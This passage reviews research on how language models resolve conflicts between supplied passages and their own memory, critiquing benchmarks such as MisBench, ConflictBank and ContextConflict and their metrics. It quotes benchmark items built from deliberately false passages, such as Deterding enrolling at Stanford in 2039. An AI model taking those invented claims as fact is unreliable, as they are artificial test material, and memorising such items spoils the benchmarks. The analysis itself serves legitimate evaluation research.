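Sun and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly by using the same contradictions in several tasks. They first identified the answer a model consistently gave, then found a real document that supported a different answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the document to create an implausible version. In one rewritten passage, an alien dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

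When the models only had to copy out the relevant sentence, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted their own knowledge. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted that knowledge, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on the implausible versions because it relied on its memory instead. GPT-5.2 also relied on the passage when it shouldn't have, and its accuracy fell sharply when it had to ignore a plausible passage and use only its own knowledge.

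Those plausible passages are not necessarily false, because Sun and colleagues chose questions with more than one acceptable answer. GPT-5.2's low score therefore shows how often it failed to follow an instruction, not how often misinformation deceived it.

In one task, the models had to report both their own answer and the passage's. Repeating the passage added no evidence, but it raised the share of errors in which a model gave only the passage's answer from 32.0% to 45.7%.

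A model's memory can also conflict with the text when it grades answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check free-text replies against a reference answer. GPT-4o rejected a reply that agreed with the reference because the reply also repeated dangerous dental advice from the passage. For this reason, they used multiple-choice questions in most of their main tests.

### An attempt to reconcile the results

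In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata argues that the earlier studies disagree because they examined different situations. If a model sees only a document, the document's coherence should matter most. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, how well it learned the fact should matter most. If the instructions specify which source to use, they should outweigh both.

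The paper tests this with 450 PopQA questions and a one-line false statement about each. The last three columns show how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Correct with no passage | False statement alone | After a reminder of its answer | After answering in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
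| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |

Whether the subject was well known also made more difference after the model had answered. When Claude saw only the false statement, it adopted it on 100% of the questions about obscure subjects and 98.7% of those about well-known ones. When Claude had already answered in an earlier turn, it adopted the false statement on 95.3% and 71.7%, respectively. These results support the distinction between the first two situations, although Gemini's rates barely changed.

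The structure of the conversation may not have been the only cause of the change, although the paper says that nothing else differed between the last two columns. The prompt in the last condition also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which could by itself have made the models more cautious. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies took neither side, so its 53.4% does not mean that it kept its answer the rest of the time.

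Several figures in the paper's account of earlier work are wrong or misleading. It says that the models in Longpre and colleagues' study ignored the document about 47% of the time. According to the summary of that study in *Rich Knowledge Sources*, the models followed the altered passage 47% of the time and kept their original answer only 17% of the time, which gives an M_R of 27%.

The paper contrasts this with a 96% rate of following fluent passages, which it attributes to Xie and colleagues. The closest match in their tables is ChatGPT's M_R of 3.7% on PopQA, from a test with two opposing passages instead of one. The paper gets its "49-percentage-point gap" by subtracting a supposed rate of keeping the memory answer from a rate of abandoning it. If both rates measure abandonment, the comparison is 73% against 96%, a gap of 23 points. Coherence may still explain much of that gap, since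 Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of passage within one study, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence.

The paper also attributes the low M_R in *Rich Knowledge Sources* to the volume of evidence, although a model trained on many passages scored just as low when given only one. Another contradiction it describes is between Xie and colleagues and a study it credits to Augenstein, but the citation for that study is to Xie and colleagues' paper, which reported both results. It reports Sun and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2 accurately.

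The paper misreports one of its own results. It states that GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 94.6% of questions about well-known subjects, even after answering in an earlier turn, and uses this figure to show how easily a fluent document could override a famous fact. Its results table gives 71.0% for those questions and 94.6% for questions about obscure subjects.

### What one passage can establish

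If a model reliably gives the right answer with no passage but switches to the false one after reading a passage, the passage caused the switch. Single-passage tests measure this well, but they are less informative about a model that keeps its answer. A model that ignored all supplied text would get a perfect M_R of 1 whenever its memory was right, including on the single-passage part of MisBench, but it couldn't answer questions about last week's news.

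Questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the passage is correct can reveal a model that ignores every passage. Let f be the share of false passages whose answer a model adopts, and c the share of correct ones. Both shares are 0 for a model that ignores every passage and 1 for a model that copies every passage, so c − f is zero for both. The difference is large and positive only when a model accepts correct passages more readily than false ones.

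Jin and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation, using 1 − M_R for each share. On Natural Questions, FLAN-T5-XXL scored highest of their eight models, at 7 points (97.2% − 90.2%). ChatGPT scored −33 points, subject to the doubts about its scoring. None of these older models was much more likely to accept correct passages than false ones, though differences in the questions and in how the passages were written make the comparison less reliable.

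Even a high c − f would not show that a model can judge between sources, because the model could achieve it entirely from memory, by recognizing false claims about familiar subjects and accepting everything else. A model that believes any coherent paragraph it reads alone might still prefer the better-supported of two, which researchers can test only by giving it both.

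## Experiments with a correct and a false passage side by side

A model that receives a correct passage and a false one cannot simply repeat the supplied text, because the passages give different answers. Adding a correct passage to a false one usually makes models much more accurate. This improvement is hard to interpret because the correct passage both gives the model something to compare with the false one and puts the right answer in the prompt, so even a model that copied from either passage at random would become more accurate.

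### Writing two fluent passages

In 2023, Xie and colleagues wanted to give models two passages that read equally well. They asked each model a question without a passage and had it write its answer in one paragraph and its reasons in another. The second paragraph became the passage supporting the answer the model gave from memory. They then chose a different answer of the same type, such as another city or person, and had ChatGPT write a short text supporting it, inventing details as needed. When the question was about the capital of the Kingdom of France, the model's own passage explained why Paris was a sensible choice. The opposing passage placed the royal palace in Néma, a town in Mauritania, and cited the French government's website.

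The questions came from PopQA and from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether a basketball game could fit within the Six-Day War. For StrategyQA, the researchers had ChatGPT defend the opposite of the model's yes-or-no answer.

A separate program, trained to detect whether one text supports another, then rejected passages that did not clearly back their answers. Its results matched human judgment on 99% of 200 sampled passages. The researchers also showed each model the paragraph it had written and dropped the question if the model's answer changed, which happened on 4.7% of PopQA questions for ChatGPT and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, an open model. After filtering, 7,947 of the original 14,267 PopQA questions remained for ChatGPT but only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Comparisons between models are rough because each model faced a different set of questions.

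Models resisted these fluent passages much less than passages with swapped names. With swapped names, the larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models kept their answers from memory more often than the smaller ones, perhaps because they were better at detecting that the text made no sense. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model resisted a fluent passage and found that 34 involved an ambiguity, common sense or a question that revealed its own answer. These included a passage claiming that snow is black and another claiming that EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event.

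The two methods differed in content as well as coherence. A generated passage supports the new answer throughout, while a swapped one still contains the model's own reasons for the old answer.

### One passage on each side

The table gives M_R on PopQA for each mix of passages. "For" means a passage supports the model's memory answer, and "against" means it supports the rival answer.

| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against |
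|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

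When given only opposing passages, ChatGPT kept 3.7% of its memory answers and GPT-4 kept 8.9%. When given one supporting and one opposing passage, they kept 43.0% and 65.4%, though the paper elsewhere gives 61.9% for GPT-4 in what appears to be the same condition. Xie and colleagues describe this pattern as strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that agrees with what one already believes.

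Most of the rise needs no such bias. Suppose that a model answers from memory on a share r of the questions and otherwise copies a passage at random. If all the passages oppose its memory, M_R equals r. If there is one on each side, half of the copied answers match its memory by luck, so:

M_R = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

This predicts 51.9% for ChatGPT and 54.5% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's actual figure was about nine points below its prediction, so on this measure it leaned slightly toward the passage that contradicted it. GPT-4's was 11 points above its prediction. Of the other six models, only the two Llama 2 models exceeded their predictions by more than two points, each by about seven.

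The instructions also differed between the two conditions. When all the passages were on one side, the instruction was to use the information "and your knowledge", but the prompt omitted those three words when the passages disagreed. This omission should have lowered M_R in the paired test, so it can't explain the rise.

A test with very short passages gives better evidence that ChatGPT leans toward its memory. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages, one of which they had replaced with a bare statement of that passage's answer. Shortening the passage that contradicted ChatGPT's memory raised the share of memory answers from 42.7% to 79.9%, while shortening the one that supported its memory barely changed the share (43.9%). ChatGPT apparently needed an argument to accept an unfamiliar answer but only a statement to accept a familiar one. Familiarity also mattered for GPT-4, whose M_R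 reached 80% on questions about the best-known subjects. Leaning toward memory is not necessarily a mistake, since a reliable memory is a reason to believe one passage over another.

Each model wrote its own supporting text, while ChatGPT wrote all the rival texts. GPT-4 may therefore have favored its own texts, and scored higher, partly because they were better written. Xie and colleagues don't report checking this. They did compare rival texts in a pilot with 1,000 examples, where GPT-4's were no more persuasive than ChatGPT's.

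The models rarely abstained on PopQA, even when the passages were evenly split. ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" for 0.6% of the questions and GPT-4 for 5.3%. On StrategyQA, the figures were 33.7% and 20.0%. M_R excludes "Uncertain" replies on both datasets.

These scores also don't measure how often the models preferred the correct passage, because some of the memory answers were wrong, and for those questions the rival passage is the correct one. If half of ChatGPT's memory answers were wrong, roughly the share before filtering, an M_R of 43.0% would be compatible with anywhere from 7% correct answers among those that took a side (if ChatGPT kept only wrong memory answers) to 93% (if it kept only right ones).

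### Majorities

All eight models gave their answers from memory more often when two of three passages supported those answers than when two opposed them. ChatGPT did so 86.2% of the time in the first case and 30.0% in the second. Copying a passage at random would have given about 68% and 36%, so ChatGPT followed the majority more often than random copying would.

A majority of passages on one side also gives a fairer test of the lean toward memory, because a neutral model would follow the majority equally often whether or not it agreed with the model's memory. GPT-4 followed the majority 91.0% of the time when it agreed with the model's memory and 49.7% when it didn't. For ChatGPT, the figures were 86.2% and 70.0%. Six of the eight models leaned toward memory, while Llama2-70B and PaLM2 leaned away from it. PaLM2's result is doubtful because its score with one supporting passage against two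 opposing ones is identical to its score with no supporting passages.

Following the majority of passages makes sense when they come from independent sources. In these tests, ChatGPT often wrote several passages for the same invented claim, so a second passage added little information. Repetition could easily mislead a model that treated each passage as independent evidence.

Increasing the passages on each side from one to two raised M_R in seven of the eight models on PopQA. Xie and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias grows with the amount of supporting text. But the larger sets also included human-written text, such as Wikipedia passages, that supported the true answer. When the model's memory was correct, this text supported it, so the rise may reflect the quality of the added passages as much as their number. On StrategyQA, the same doubling barely changed ChatGPT's M_R, which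 went from 50.0% to 48.9%.

ChatGPT does not always favor the side with more pieces of evidence. When the researchers split the passages it had favored on StrategyQA questions into separate facts, ChatGPT switched to the intact rival passage in 38.2% of cases. The favored side now had more items in the prompt, but ChatGPT had to combine them itself.

### From ConflictBank to MisBench

*ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, replaced one part of each with something of the same type, and had Llama-3-70B write supporting text in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. ConflictBank contains 553,117 questions and covers three sources of conflict: plain misinformation, facts that change over time, and names shared by more than one person or thing. The researchers tested 12 open models,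 the newest from 2024. Every model had an M_R below 50% when given only a false passage, but M_R rose above 50% when a correct passage was added.

The following year, Peng and colleagues built MisBench, a similar benchmark with more styles and harder questions. Of its 431,113 questions, 347,892 require a single fact from Wikidata. The other 83,221 are multi-hop questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born, which require combining two facts.

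One of the paper's examples concerns the designer Sebastian Deterding. The correct answer to the question of where he studied is the University of Hamburg, and each type of false passage supports Stanford:

- A factual conflict simply changes the answer. The passage says that Deterding attended Stanford and cites invented studies of its design program.
- A temporal conflict adds future dates. The passage says that he enrolled at Stanford in May 2039.
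- A semantic conflict changes the description of the subject. The passage describes an American designer called Sebastian Deterding, born in California in 1980, who enrolled at Stanford in 1998.

Llama-3-70B wrote all the passages, correct and false, each in six styles: Wikipedia entry, news report, science reference, blog, technical language and confident language. There are 18 false passages per question, about 7.76 million in total. Peng and colleagues report 10,346,712 "pieces of misinformation", but that number includes the correct passages.

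Peng and colleagues' filters removed more than half of the single-fact claims. They first discarded refusals and texts of the wrong length, then used a language program to check that each passage supported its claim. The second step cut the number of claims from 765,583 to 434,028. They also required each false passage to be close enough in meaning to the question, which left 347,892. Three annotators examined 500 examples and reported agreement rates between 92% and 97% on whether the false passages supported their claims and contradicted the correct text. The remaining passages are clear and on topic, which makes answers easy to score. Real misinformation is often vaguer, so a model may respond to it differently.

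Peng and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and members of the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, all from 2024. Each model chose among the correct answer, the misinformation answer, an irrelevant answer, "Not sure" and "Not in the options". They shuffled the order of the options and, in the paired test, the order of the passages.

### What the second passage adds

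With one false passage, every model's M_R was below 20%. That corresponds to a TendCM below −0.6, or at least four misinformation answers for every correct one. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to answer "according to your own knowledge". But the prompt also put the false passage under the heading "Evidence", which may have suggested that the model should use it.

When a correct passage was added, the models generally favored the correct answer, and the larger ones did so more strongly. Peng and colleagues show these scores only in charts, but favoring the correct answer means a TendCM above 0, so adding the correct passage must have raised a typical model's score by more than 0.6. They conclude that models are better at comparing passages than at judging one alone.

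The random-copying model from the previous test shows why this does not follow. Its M_R is r when it is given one false passage and (1 + r)/2 when it is given one correct and one false passage. The corresponding TendCM scores are 2r − 1 and r.

| Share answered from memory (r) | TendCM with one false passage | TendCM with a correct passage added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
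| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

A model in the last row goes from mostly wrong to mostly right without comparing the two passages. A paired TendCM is evidence that a model compares them only if it exceeds that model's own single-passage M_R.

The main test includes only questions that the model already answers correctly, so the correct passage always agrees with the model's memory. A model could therefore get even a much higher score by choosing the passage with the familiar answer and ignoring every other difference between the texts. Xie and colleagues' experiment with bare answers suggests that models do something like this.

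Questions that the model cannot answer from memory would better test whether it compares the passages, since familiarity with the answer would not help. Peng and colleagues ran such a test on multi-hop questions, but again they give the results only as a chart. Even a positive score would not show what the model had compared. In the Deterding example, the correct passage refers to his official biography and his personal website. The false one cites a study, a survey and a magazine article about Stanford's design program, none of which says that he went there. A careful reader should prefer the correct passage for that reason, but the passages differ partly because Llama-3-70B was told to provide "comprehensive evidence" in the correct one and fictional events and studies in the false one.

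Another control would replace the correct passage with a second false one that supports a different wrong answer. The passages would still disagree, but neither would support the right answer. If models returned to their memory answers in this condition, the disagreement itself must have made them more cautious. If they didn't, most of the gain in the paired test probably came from having the right answer in the prompt.

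The effect of model size is also unsettled. In MisBench, larger models favored the correct passage more. ConflictBank found the opposite within each model family. The average M_R of Llama 2, for example, fell by 5.12% from 7 billion to 13 billion weights, and by another 6.37% at 70 billion. The two benchmarks were built in much the same way, but ConflictBank tested older models and took the most probable option as the answer. Its models may also have differed more in how strongly passage order affected them.

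### Detecting false passages

Peng and colleagues also showed models one passage at a time and asked whether each was misinformation. The table gives the share of false passages that each model identified for questions that need a single fact. The first three columns of results cover questions that the model could answer without a passage, and the last covers those it could not.

| Model | Factual, known | Temporal, known | Semantic, known | Factual, not known |
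|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 99.3% | 94.0% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2% | 85.0% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.2% | 36.3% | 13.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 95.0% | 64.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.5% | 93.1% | 63.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 48.3% | 16.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 99.3% | 71.2% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.2% | 77.4% | 57.5% | 43.8% |

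Because the scores in the last column are not much lower than those for known facts, Peng and colleagues conclude that models can spot misinformation from inconsistencies in the text, even without knowing the right answer. But every passage in this test was false, so a model that always replied "yes" would score 100%, and one that answered at random would score 50%. A model inclined to reply "yes" to any passage would also do nearly as well on unfamiliar facts as on familiar ones, the pattern they take as a sign of skill.

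The Qwen results suggest that a model's readiness to say "yes" strongly affects its score. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, identified 73.5% of the factual conflicts and the next one up only 14.2%, while the largest did worse than the smallest. The ability to detect errors is unlikely to rise and fall like this with size. Measuring that ability also requires knowing how often each model calls correct passages misinformation. If Qwen2.5-3B did so 73.5% of the time, it would have no ability to tell correct passages from false ones. MisBench already contains six correct passages for every question, so researchers could easily run this check.

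GPT-4o labeled 91.4% of the factual passages as misinformation when it knew the right answer, but its M_R on questions with such passages was below 20%. So when answering questions, it usually repeated the answers in passages that it usually rejected when asked to judge them. Either its rejections partly reflected a general suspicion of passages, or it did not apply its judgment of a passage when answering.

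The same problem affects Peng and colleagues' proposed method for improving detection. The model receives a Wikipedia description of the subject, writes its own account from it, and decides whether that account or the original passage is more likely to be misinformation. Llama-3-8B's score on factual conflicts rose from 18.2% to 70.7%. But the method replaces a yes/no judgment with a choice between two texts, and the correct answer is always the original passage. Guessing would score 50%, so most of the increase could occur without the model getting better at judging misinformation. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.8% with the method on single-fact questions, slightly worse than guessing.

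### Future dates and shared names

Models identified the temporal passages most reliably, but these passages describe events in 2039 as if they had already happened. A model can reject them by the date alone, without knowing anything about Deterding. A high detection rate therefore does not show that it can recognize outdated information, which temporal conflicts are supposed to represent. Outdated text, such as an old newspaper article, has a plausible date and may once have been accurate.

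The future dates also raise doubts about the other scores. Someone could study at Hamburg and then enroll at Stanford in 2039, and the question gives no date, so a model might choose Stanford because it treats the latest information as the most relevant. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports a similar tendency in conflicts among text summaries, numerical data and tool outputs, where models followed the more recent source more consistently than the one the prompt described as more reliable.

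With the semantic passages, it is unclear whether the misinformation answer is wrong. If the text describes another person called Sebastian Deterding, the answer may be true of him. A reader given only that passage and asked "Which educational institution did Sebastian Deterding attend?" would reasonably say Stanford. With both passages, the best reply is that they seem to describe two people, but none of the five options says this.

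The wording of the question can greatly affect the result. In ConflictBank's paired test, Su and colleagues added the relevant year to questions about temporal conflicts and a description of the person or thing to those about semantic conflicts. Llama-3-70B's M_R dropped from 67.52% to 8.31%, which they take as a sign that more detailed text makes models trust a passage more. A simpler explanation is that the added details changed the correct answer. If the question is where someone worked in 2035, the model should answer from the passage about 2035 rather than from memory, so a low M_R means that it interpreted the question correctly.

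Only one of MisBench's three conflict types, factual conflict, clearly tests whether a model prefers correct evidence to misinformation. An average over all three also reflects how the model handles strange dates and shared names.

### Writing style

Peng and colleagues also compared the six styles in the single-passage test. Wikipedia entries and science references misled models most on single-fact questions, while news reports and confident language misled them most on multi-hop questions. The researchers conclude that formal writing is more convincing when a model only needs to match a fact, and narrative writing when the model has to reason.

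Word overlap and predictability offer a partial explanation for the single-fact result. Formal passages shared longer runs of words with the question, averaging 3.51 words for Wikipedia entries and 2.71 for news reports. They were also more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model. The same differences appear on multi-hop questions, where Wikipedia entries averaged 3.58 words and news reports 2.32. Yet news reports were more misleading on those questions, so overlap and predictability cannot explain both results.

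The rewriting instructions may have changed more than the style. They required Llama-3-70B to leave the underlying content alone, but also to add supporting data and quotations from credible sources to the news reports, and references to the science texts. These additions may look like extra evidence. Testing style alone would require keeping the number of quotations, figures and sources equal across versions.

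### ContextConflict

In September 2026, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested newer models on a new, more varied dataset called ContextConflict. Its 5,781 examples cover six kinds of disagreement between passages. Three kinds (misinformation, conflicting inferences and changes over time) have a single correct answer. For the other three, which include different people with the same name, the model should write a summary that covers every side. This treats shared names more sensibly than MisBench does, because it does not require one of the passages to be false.

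The misinformation part has 1,004 examples, averaging 2.66 passages each. They come from ConflictBank and from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. For the SciFact claims, GPT-5 wrote opposing evidence in the same scientific style. It was told not to simply insert "not" into the original, but it could alter a finding or describe a different experimental result. The correct answers came from the source datasets or human annotators, and people reviewed 30% of the altered examples.

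One question is whether metformin, a diabetes drug, reduces established lung scarring in mice. One of the three passages correctly reports that it does. The other two argue that it would not: one cites an experiment on patients' cells, and the other claims that the process metformin activates is harmful. A model that chooses the answer most passages support gets this question wrong.

These were the results on the misinformation examples. Faithfulness here is the share of the statements in a reply that the supplied passages support.

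| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.4% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5% | 68.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness and the second-lowest accuracy. The two measures can diverge because a false passage can support a statement just as well as a true one. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not show how the best current models perform.

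The paper also looked for signs that models detect conflicts internally. It trained a simple classifier on activations inside Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. In the middle and later layers, the classifier could usually tell prompts with conflicting passages from consistent ones. For most conflict types, it had an over 85% chance of ranking a conflicting prompt above a consistent one. This seems to show that the model detects conflicts it fails to resolve. But for misinformation, the paper made the consistent prompts by deleting the false passages, so the classifier could have relied on the length of the prompt or the number of passages. Consistent prompts of the same length would rule that out.

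Accuracy alone does not show how strongly a model prefers correct evidence to misinformation, because an incorrect reply might repeat a false passage, give an unrelated answer or decline to choose. GPT-5's accuracy was 61.5%. If all of its errors repeated misinformation, its TendCM would be 0.23, and if none did, it would be 1. The range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 0.09 to 1. For Gemini, whose accuracy was 38.6%, it is −0.23 to 1, so its low accuracy does not establish a preference for misinformation.

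Abstentions could even change the ranking. Suppose Gemini abstained on 40% of the questions and repeated misinformation on the remaining 21.4% that it did not get right. Its TendCM would be (38.6 − 21.4)/(38.6 + 21.4), or about 0.29. If GPT-5 never abstained and all of its wrong answers repeated misinformation, Gemini would score higher despite being 23 percentage points less accurate.

Unlike MisBench's main TendCM results, ContextConflict's accuracies also include questions that the model could not answer correctly without the passages, because ContextConflict has no closed-book filter. On those questions, the model may fail because it cannot tell which scientific claim is true, whereas a failure on MisBench's questions means that it changed an answer it had previously got right. The number of passages varies too. In the metformin example, a model that copied a passage at random would be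 right a third of the time, compared with half the time in MisBench's paired test.

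## Probabilities, belief ratings and tests against Bayes' rule

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 with no passage and 0.55 after reading a false one. Its answer is still Paris, so M_R and TendCM don't reflect the drop, but measures based on probabilities or ratings do. These measures also let researchers compare the change with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Under that rule, a model that keeps its memory answer when two passages conflict is often right to do so, and doing so requires no skill at judging evidence.

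### How far a passage shifts the probabilities

In 2024, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* proposed two scores for this purpose. The persuasion score measures how much a passage c changes the model's answers to a question q:

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln[ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum is over every possible answer a, which has probability p(a | c, q) after the passage and p(a | q) at the baseline. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured here in nats.

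If the baseline probability of "yes" is 0.5 and a passage raises it to 0.9, the score is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. A passage that lowers it to 0.1 also scores 0.37. The score therefore measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a high score does not show that the model adopted the passage's answer. The researchers compared scores with the model's answers across 122 kinds of fact. Passages whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than the others for 59% of the kinds on open questions, but for only 34% on yes/no questions.

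The susceptibility score belongs to a question about a particular person or thing. It is the average persuasion score over a set of passages, weighted by how common each passage is:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Susceptibility equals the mutual information between passage and answer, which is how much our uncertainty about the model's answer falls once we know which passage it read. This holds only if the baseline is the model's answer probabilities averaged over the whole set of passages, not its probabilities with no passage. However, the averaged baseline can hide the effect of misinformation. Suppose a set consists of two passages for the same false answer, and each raises that answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The average over the set is then 0.9, so both passages' scores and the susceptibility are 0, even though both passages made the false answer much more likely.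 The scores are informative only if the passages support a variety of answers.

The researchers applied the scores to six Pythia models, a family of open models from 2023 with public training data. For each kind of fact, such as official languages, they used 50 real names, 50 invented ones and 600 short passages. Passages were almost always more persuasive when they mentioned the name in the question. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive on yes/no questions, but generally not on open ones.

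When the 6.9-billion-parameter model answered open questions, its answers about real names were significantly less susceptible than its answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). These results support the idea that answers about familiar facts are harder to change.

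The scores also distinguish between questions with similar M_R. Questions with a high M_R never had very high susceptibility, but susceptibility varied widely among those with a low M_R, probably because a model changes less when it abandons a guess than when it abandons an answer it was sure of.

### Which source the model favors

When a passage agrees with a model's memory, we can't easily tell which of the two produced the answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by using facts about fictional people, buildings, organizations and other entities. They took 373 entities from an earlier dataset and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, a small business owner called Sarah Kim has a birth date of October 15, 1986 in one table and August 14, 1987 in the other. Without further information, the 13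 open models in the study chose the altered details between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version looked more plausible.

The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals. A model had to pick option A or B, and the source preference (SP) is the change in its probability of picking A:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

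If a model gives A a probability of 0.52 without sources and 0.70 when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, SP is 0.18. Schuster and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged over all the pairs.

Every model preferred a table with a source to one labeled "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

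This ranking is a sensible default, but following it is not the same as preferring correct evidence. Sarah Kim does not exist, so neither date of birth is true. SP shows which cues influence a model when it has no other reason to choose. Whether those cues lead to the truth depends on the sources, and Schuster and colleagues note that no ranking is right in every context.

Repetition easily overturned the ranking. Further tests compared a government table with social media content in three arrangements. The middle column gives the average change in SP, in percentage points, relative to the case with one table on each side.

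| Support for the social media side | Change in SP | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 | Social media |

A second copy of one user's table adds no evidence, but it had nearly as much effect on the models as a second user with a table of their own. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, even though independent confirmation from a second user adds some evidence. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that models follow the majority of passages, because the side with more passages usually repeats its answer more often.

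Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and also told it to consider credibility. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. When neither table was repeated, the model's preference for the government table also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

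A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, so Schuster and colleagues also ran a version with a third option, "Can't be answered". These are the average probabilities that some of the models gave it:

| Model | Without sources | With sources | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4% | 45.8% | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.2% | 55.9% | +9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.9% | 41.5% | −2.4 |
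| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.8% | 40.2% | +10.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.0% | 9.5% | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 2.8% | +0.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 |

Without sources, the tables give no reason to prefer either date, so a careful reader would almost always choose the third option, abstaining. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave that option more than half of the probability. Adding sources gives a reason to choose a date, so abstention should become less common, but it became more common in two of the larger Qwen models. Of the 13 models, 11 still ranked the sources in the same order as in the forced choice.

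Finally, the researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no tables to compare. They checked these stated preferences against the models' choices between tables for 15 contrasts between sources in each of the 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model favored the same source both times, but significantly more strongly when asked directly. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing between tables. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, unlike the other models, favored younger people over older ones in their choices, but they favored older people when asked. The models therefore differed less in their stated preferences than in their choices.

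### Belief on a five-point scale

Another way to measure belief is to ask for a rating. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked seven models to rate false claims from 1 ("strongly disbelieve") to 5 ("strongly believe"), with and without fabricated supporting evidence. The test has 4,800 items on health, technology, sports and five other subjects, at three levels of difficulty. These are average ratings for the hardest claims:

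| Model | No evidence | With fabricated evidence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 1.97 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 1.68 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 3.69 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 1.29 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 3.39 | 1.39 |

GPT-5's average belief in the easiest claims also rose, from 1.19 to 2.86. But less convincing evidence from an earlier study slightly lowered its average belief in the hardest claims, from 1.94 to 1.72.

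Wan and colleagues report that belief in the false claims rose by 93.0% on average. That percentage depends on the arbitrary choice to start the scale at 1 instead of 0. GPT-5's rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91, or about 102%. If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4, it would have risen from 0.94 to 2.91, or about 210%. The increase is 1.97 points on both scales.

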